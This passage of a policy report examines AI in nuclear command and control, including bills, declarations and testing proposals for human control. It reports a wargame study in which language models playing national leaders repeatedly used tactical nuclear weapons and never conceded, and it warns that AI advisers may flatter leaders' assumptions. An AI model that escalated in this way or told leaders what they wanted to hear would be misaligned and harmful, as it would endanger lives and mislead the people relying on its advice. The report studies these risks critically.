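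The evidence for the weaknesses themselves is fairly good. Slovic and Lin (2020) applied research on risk perception to nuclear decisions. Quist's summary in *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* lists psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number grows, and the prominence effect, in which one easily defended goal, such as national security, crowds out the others. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that psychic numbing and related biases increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. The participants were members of the public, not leaders, and the biases appeared without AI involvement.

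There is less evidence for amplification. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them in what looks like objective analysis. If a president asks why an adversary is preparing to attack, the answer might list reasons without addressing whether the adversary is preparing to attack at all. Human advisers flatter presidents too, so the danger depends on whether leaders trust the model more than their advisers, or consult it instead of someone who would disagree.

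Shanahan also expects adversaries to use AI-fabricated audio or video of leaders' statements during a crisis. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. Governments may misjudge a rival's AI too, because software quality is harder to assess than the number of ships or warheads. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States. Shanahan thinks that merely believing a rival is automating its nuclear command could be destabilising.

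In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, sees AI as a remedy for misperception. He wants the Pentagon to use AI to model how adversaries would react in a war. In his hypothetical example, American conventional weapons destroy a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they can predict an adversary better than people can.

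It is hard to see how anyone could establish that the model's percentages are accurate. To check a 10% forecast, analysts would need many similar cases to see whether the event happened in about a tenth of them, and no country has fought a war like the one in Peters' example. The model could still help planners by suggesting reactions they had not considered, but its percentages would look more reliable than they were. Ford, who is otherwise open to AI support, doubts that deterrence and the management of escalation are "automatable" at all.

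### The King's College London simulations

Peters also cites a King's College London study in which, he writes, AI employed nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. AI Frontiers similarly describes models that reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. Both descriptions are misleading. The study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), found that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts, posturing and demonstrations, in 95% of games (20 of 21). Signalling does not involve using a weapon against the enemy.

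Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, and the games lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

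Claude actually used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

The critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents in the games could only escalate a conflict, and occurred only after a player had reached the nuclear levels. This biases the games towards severe outcomes, but it does not explain the deliberate use of tactical weapons.

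Other design features make the games a poor guide to what a model would advise a real president. The models played leaders rather than advisers, and no human questioned their choices. Their goal was to win, the scenarios often heavily penalized backing down, and Payne gave one side a leader inclined to take risks. A model that uses a nuclear weapon in such a game may be responding to the game's incentives. Results also vary between simulations. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, while the most common outcomes in the simulations that RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage.

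Payne's results on time pressure are more useful for the argument about speed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Even so, behaviour that changes this much with the framing could easily change again in a newer model, and a test in calm conditions may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in a crisis.

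The games are also relevant to Peters' proposal because they required the models to predict an opponent's actions. Their predictions were often accurate in games without deadlines but sometimes failed badly under a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini once noted that an opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real attack, but wrongly predicted another threat.

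## The policies that its grantees advocate

The Ploughshares grantees that write about AI agree that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, but their proposals differ widely in how much control they require. The differences are clearest in a case where warning software wrongly reports a missile attack, officers believe it, and the president freely orders a launch. People would have made the decision and carried it out, but they would have started the war by mistake.

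### Declarations

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) quotes the statement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022. Britain's defence AI strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. A joint paper by the three countries went further by also covering all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

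The main later statement followed a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That wording covers far more than nuclear weapons, which Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention, but it is one American official's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Two months before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi had urged safeguards on AI at the White House and Trump had resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

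If governments kept these promises, no machine would order a nuclear strike. But Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to a leader who has no other information to go on. This would technically keep a human in the loop and comply with the 2024 statement, since the president still decides. The three countries' joint paper is a little more demanding, because assessing a warning is surely critical to "informing" a leader's decision. But an officer who glanced at the software's output and passed it on might satisfy it, and no outsider could check how carefully he had looked.

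Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient in his September editorial for the association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Governments have not agreed on definitions or on who would answer for a breach. He wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. The word "effective" matters because, as he told an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy in July in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), AI could erode that control even where people still gave the orders. Lin likewise prefers "meaningful human control" because the term, even without an exact definition, makes governments consider what the person is supposed to do.

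### A legal ban on autonomous launch

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of Congress's annual defence act, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. American law does not ban AI in nuclear command and control, and the section contains no penalty or reporting duty. Congress also used the section to welcome the careful use of AI in early warning and planning.

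In September 2026, two Democrats, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, asked Trump to seek a promise of human control from Xi. They wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise the human-in-the-loop principle, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). That is a stronger description than the law supports, because the law is a statement of policy, not a requirement. The law also concerns what happens after the president decides, and in the hard case people carry out the order exactly as the law intends.

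In 2023, Markey, Lieu and two other members of Congress sought an outright ban with the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft defence act for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine, reports that the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate text.

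Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March 2026, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026). Read broadly, "execution" might also cover software that checks or routes a launch order. The Senate committee's ban on AI decisions would probably allow such software. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), the decision to launch should remain solely with the commander in chief, as it would if software only checked or routed the order.

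These bans would rule out an AI-run American counterpart to Perimeter, the Soviet automatic retaliation system, but they would not prevent the false warning. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand also proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, which the committee left out. Her ban would matter if the software had also chosen the targets, but the president would still believe, because of the false warning, that an attack was under way.

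The committee's draft would give Congress a way to check whether the Pentagon complied. It would require the Pentagon's operational test office to assess military AI and autonomous weapons, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Foreign governments would not have access to the assessments or the repository. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds.

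### Tests and limits for warning software

The difficult case is an error that occurs before the president hears of it. To prevent such an error, a policy has to cover both the software and the officers who use it.

The most detailed plan is *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. It proposes that five Pentagon and nuclear weapons bodies, including US Strategic Command, write a common framework for judging AI in nuclear systems. Testers would use realistic and possibly secret data to measure how often a model invents false information. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply the framework. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced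 research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the arsenal and lacks members who specialise in AI.

Testing tired operators comes closest to the conditions of a real alarm, when an officer who questions software in a quiet laboratory may accept its answer. But the memo sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of false alarms. Strategic Command would also help write the framework and then apply it to systems it uses.

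The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) presents a broader set of options, published after a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. The report therefore recommends testing the whole team of people and software for each particular use, including its rate of false alarms. It would start with lower-risk work such as maintenance and require a new review before a tool introduced for one job could be used for a more sensitive one. Software bought to sort satellite images, for example, would need a new review before it could be used in missile warning. The Federation offered these options for discussion, and the participants did not necessarily endorse them.

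The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has taken a more general position. In her November article for the Center, Agahi writes that the outcome will depend on how reliable AI is and on safeguards to ensure that it supports rather than replaces human judgement. The software in the hard case did support a human judgement, so this standard also needs tests like the Federation's.

Lin argues that software combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken NORAD's 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Even good tests could miss such an error. In 1979, somebody had to look beyond the sensors to recognize the false alarm. A useful limit would therefore require confirmation from a source whose data does not pass through the same software.

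Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions in command systems that could lead to nuclear escalation. They might stop a machine from acting on a false alarm. They could not stop escalation ordered by the president without overriding a valid order, which would put a machine in control of the president.

### More time to decide

If a missile warning were false, a president who could safely wait until the reported missiles were due to land would discover that there had been no attack. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would make waiting easier. One panellist at the Federation's meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and others time to talk.

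Kimball also wants these governments to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. This would help if software had exaggerated a conventional threat, but not in the hard case, where the president believes he is responding to a nuclear attack.

Changes to the weapons themselves could also remove the pressure to launch on warning. Lin points out that giving up missiles in fixed silos would end the need to fire them before an enemy destroys them, although he takes no position on whether the United States should do so. A country could rely on submarines instead, but Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might find them, and a president who feared losing the submarines would again feel pressure to act early.

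Congress has moved in the opposite direction. The 2026 defence act made permanent a rule that the Air Force must deploy at least 400 land-based missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The article calls the figure arbitrary and credits Ploughshares among its funders. That credit is a rare documented link between Ploughshares' money and a publication on a policy that affects the decision window, though the article does not discuss AI.

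Foreign governments could use satellites to verify that silo missiles had been removed, but they could not verify a president's intention to wait. More time also would not stop a president who chose to launch early, or who believed a false assessment that an enemy was about to attack.

### Lin's objection and the replies

Lin doubts that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems could work. Under earlier arms control agreements, countries could use satellites to watch a rival build silos and submarines or test missiles. AI development takes place indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise what that code is for. Lin calls such limits "fundamentally unverifiable". Each country would also give up potentially useful technology without knowing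 whether its rivals had done the same.

The objection is most serious where a country could gain a lot by cheating. If it secretly used AI to find a rival's submarines, it could gain a great military advantage, so an unverified promise not to do so would be worth little. It would gain much less by secretly letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, because automatic retaliation can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. A government also has strong reasons of its own to avoid an accidental launch.

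Lin recommends that countries limit their own use of AI. A government that starts a war over a false alarm harms itself, so it has reason to fix its software whatever its rivals do. He considers a use of AI less risky if:

- the stakes are low;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against known facts;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
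- they can limit the damage from a failure.

The warning software in the hard case does badly on at least three of Lin's conditions, because the stakes are extremely high, officers have only minutes to review the result, and nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch. Lin does not call for a ban, but his conditions are strong reasons not to rely on such software.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed country carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. These reviews would now have to cover AI too. They need no foreign inspectors and could examine every step from sensor to president. However, rivals would have to take the results on trust, and a government could ignore its own reviewers.

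Confidence-building measures are a more modest form of cooperation. Participants at the Federation's meeting doubted that governments could build an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation system, with its treaty and inspectors. The Federation suggests starting with shared terms, exchanges on testing methods and regular talks. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

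Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks critics often overstate the obstacles to agreement. Armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as quickly as the pace of AI research suggests. Testing standards for commercial AI are also already partly public, and governments could refer to these without revealing secret programmes. A shared standard would not solve Lin's problem, because it does not reveal whether a rival follows it. It could still reduce misunderstandings, such as those that arise when American and Chinese officials mean different things by NC3.

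In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) called the 2024 statement an important starting point and hoped Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures to reduce risk. His main concern was still AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true". AsiaOne reports that the Shenzhen understanding included "other safeguards" but does not specify them.

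### Advocacy and influence

Encode, an AI policy group, makes the clearest claim of success. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that Encode helped develop Section 1638 and led the coalition that supported it. Lieu's office credits Lieu and Markey with writing the provision, and both accounts may be true. Encode does not name the coalition's members, so its statement is not evidence for or against involvement by Ploughshares or its grantees.

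The grantees' work in 2026 is harder to connect with what governments did. Markey spoke at the Federation's meeting in February, and the Senate committee adopted its ban on AI launch decisions in June. But he had wanted a ban since 2023, and Liang traces most of the committee's text to a bill by two other senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Shenzhen understanding followed Kimball's September editorial, but it also followed Xi's own appeal for safeguards and the letter from Lieu and Markey. The order of events does not establish that any grantee made a difference. Much better evidence would be an official crediting a grantee, or Congress adopting a clause that a grantee had drafted, but no such evidence has come to light for the 2026 proposals.

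There is also no evidence that Ploughshares itself endorsed any of these bills or statements. Its women's network raised the idea of stronger norms on AI but named no policy. Ploughshares may still have signed a coalition letter or issued a statement that its grant lists and annual reports do not mention.

There is also no evidence, including in its grant lists, that work Ploughshares funded around the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed AI, though grantees could have raised the subject with delegates. Perry World House reports that the conference ended without consensus even after its chair cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles, so no campaigner could have secured an agreed text on AI there.
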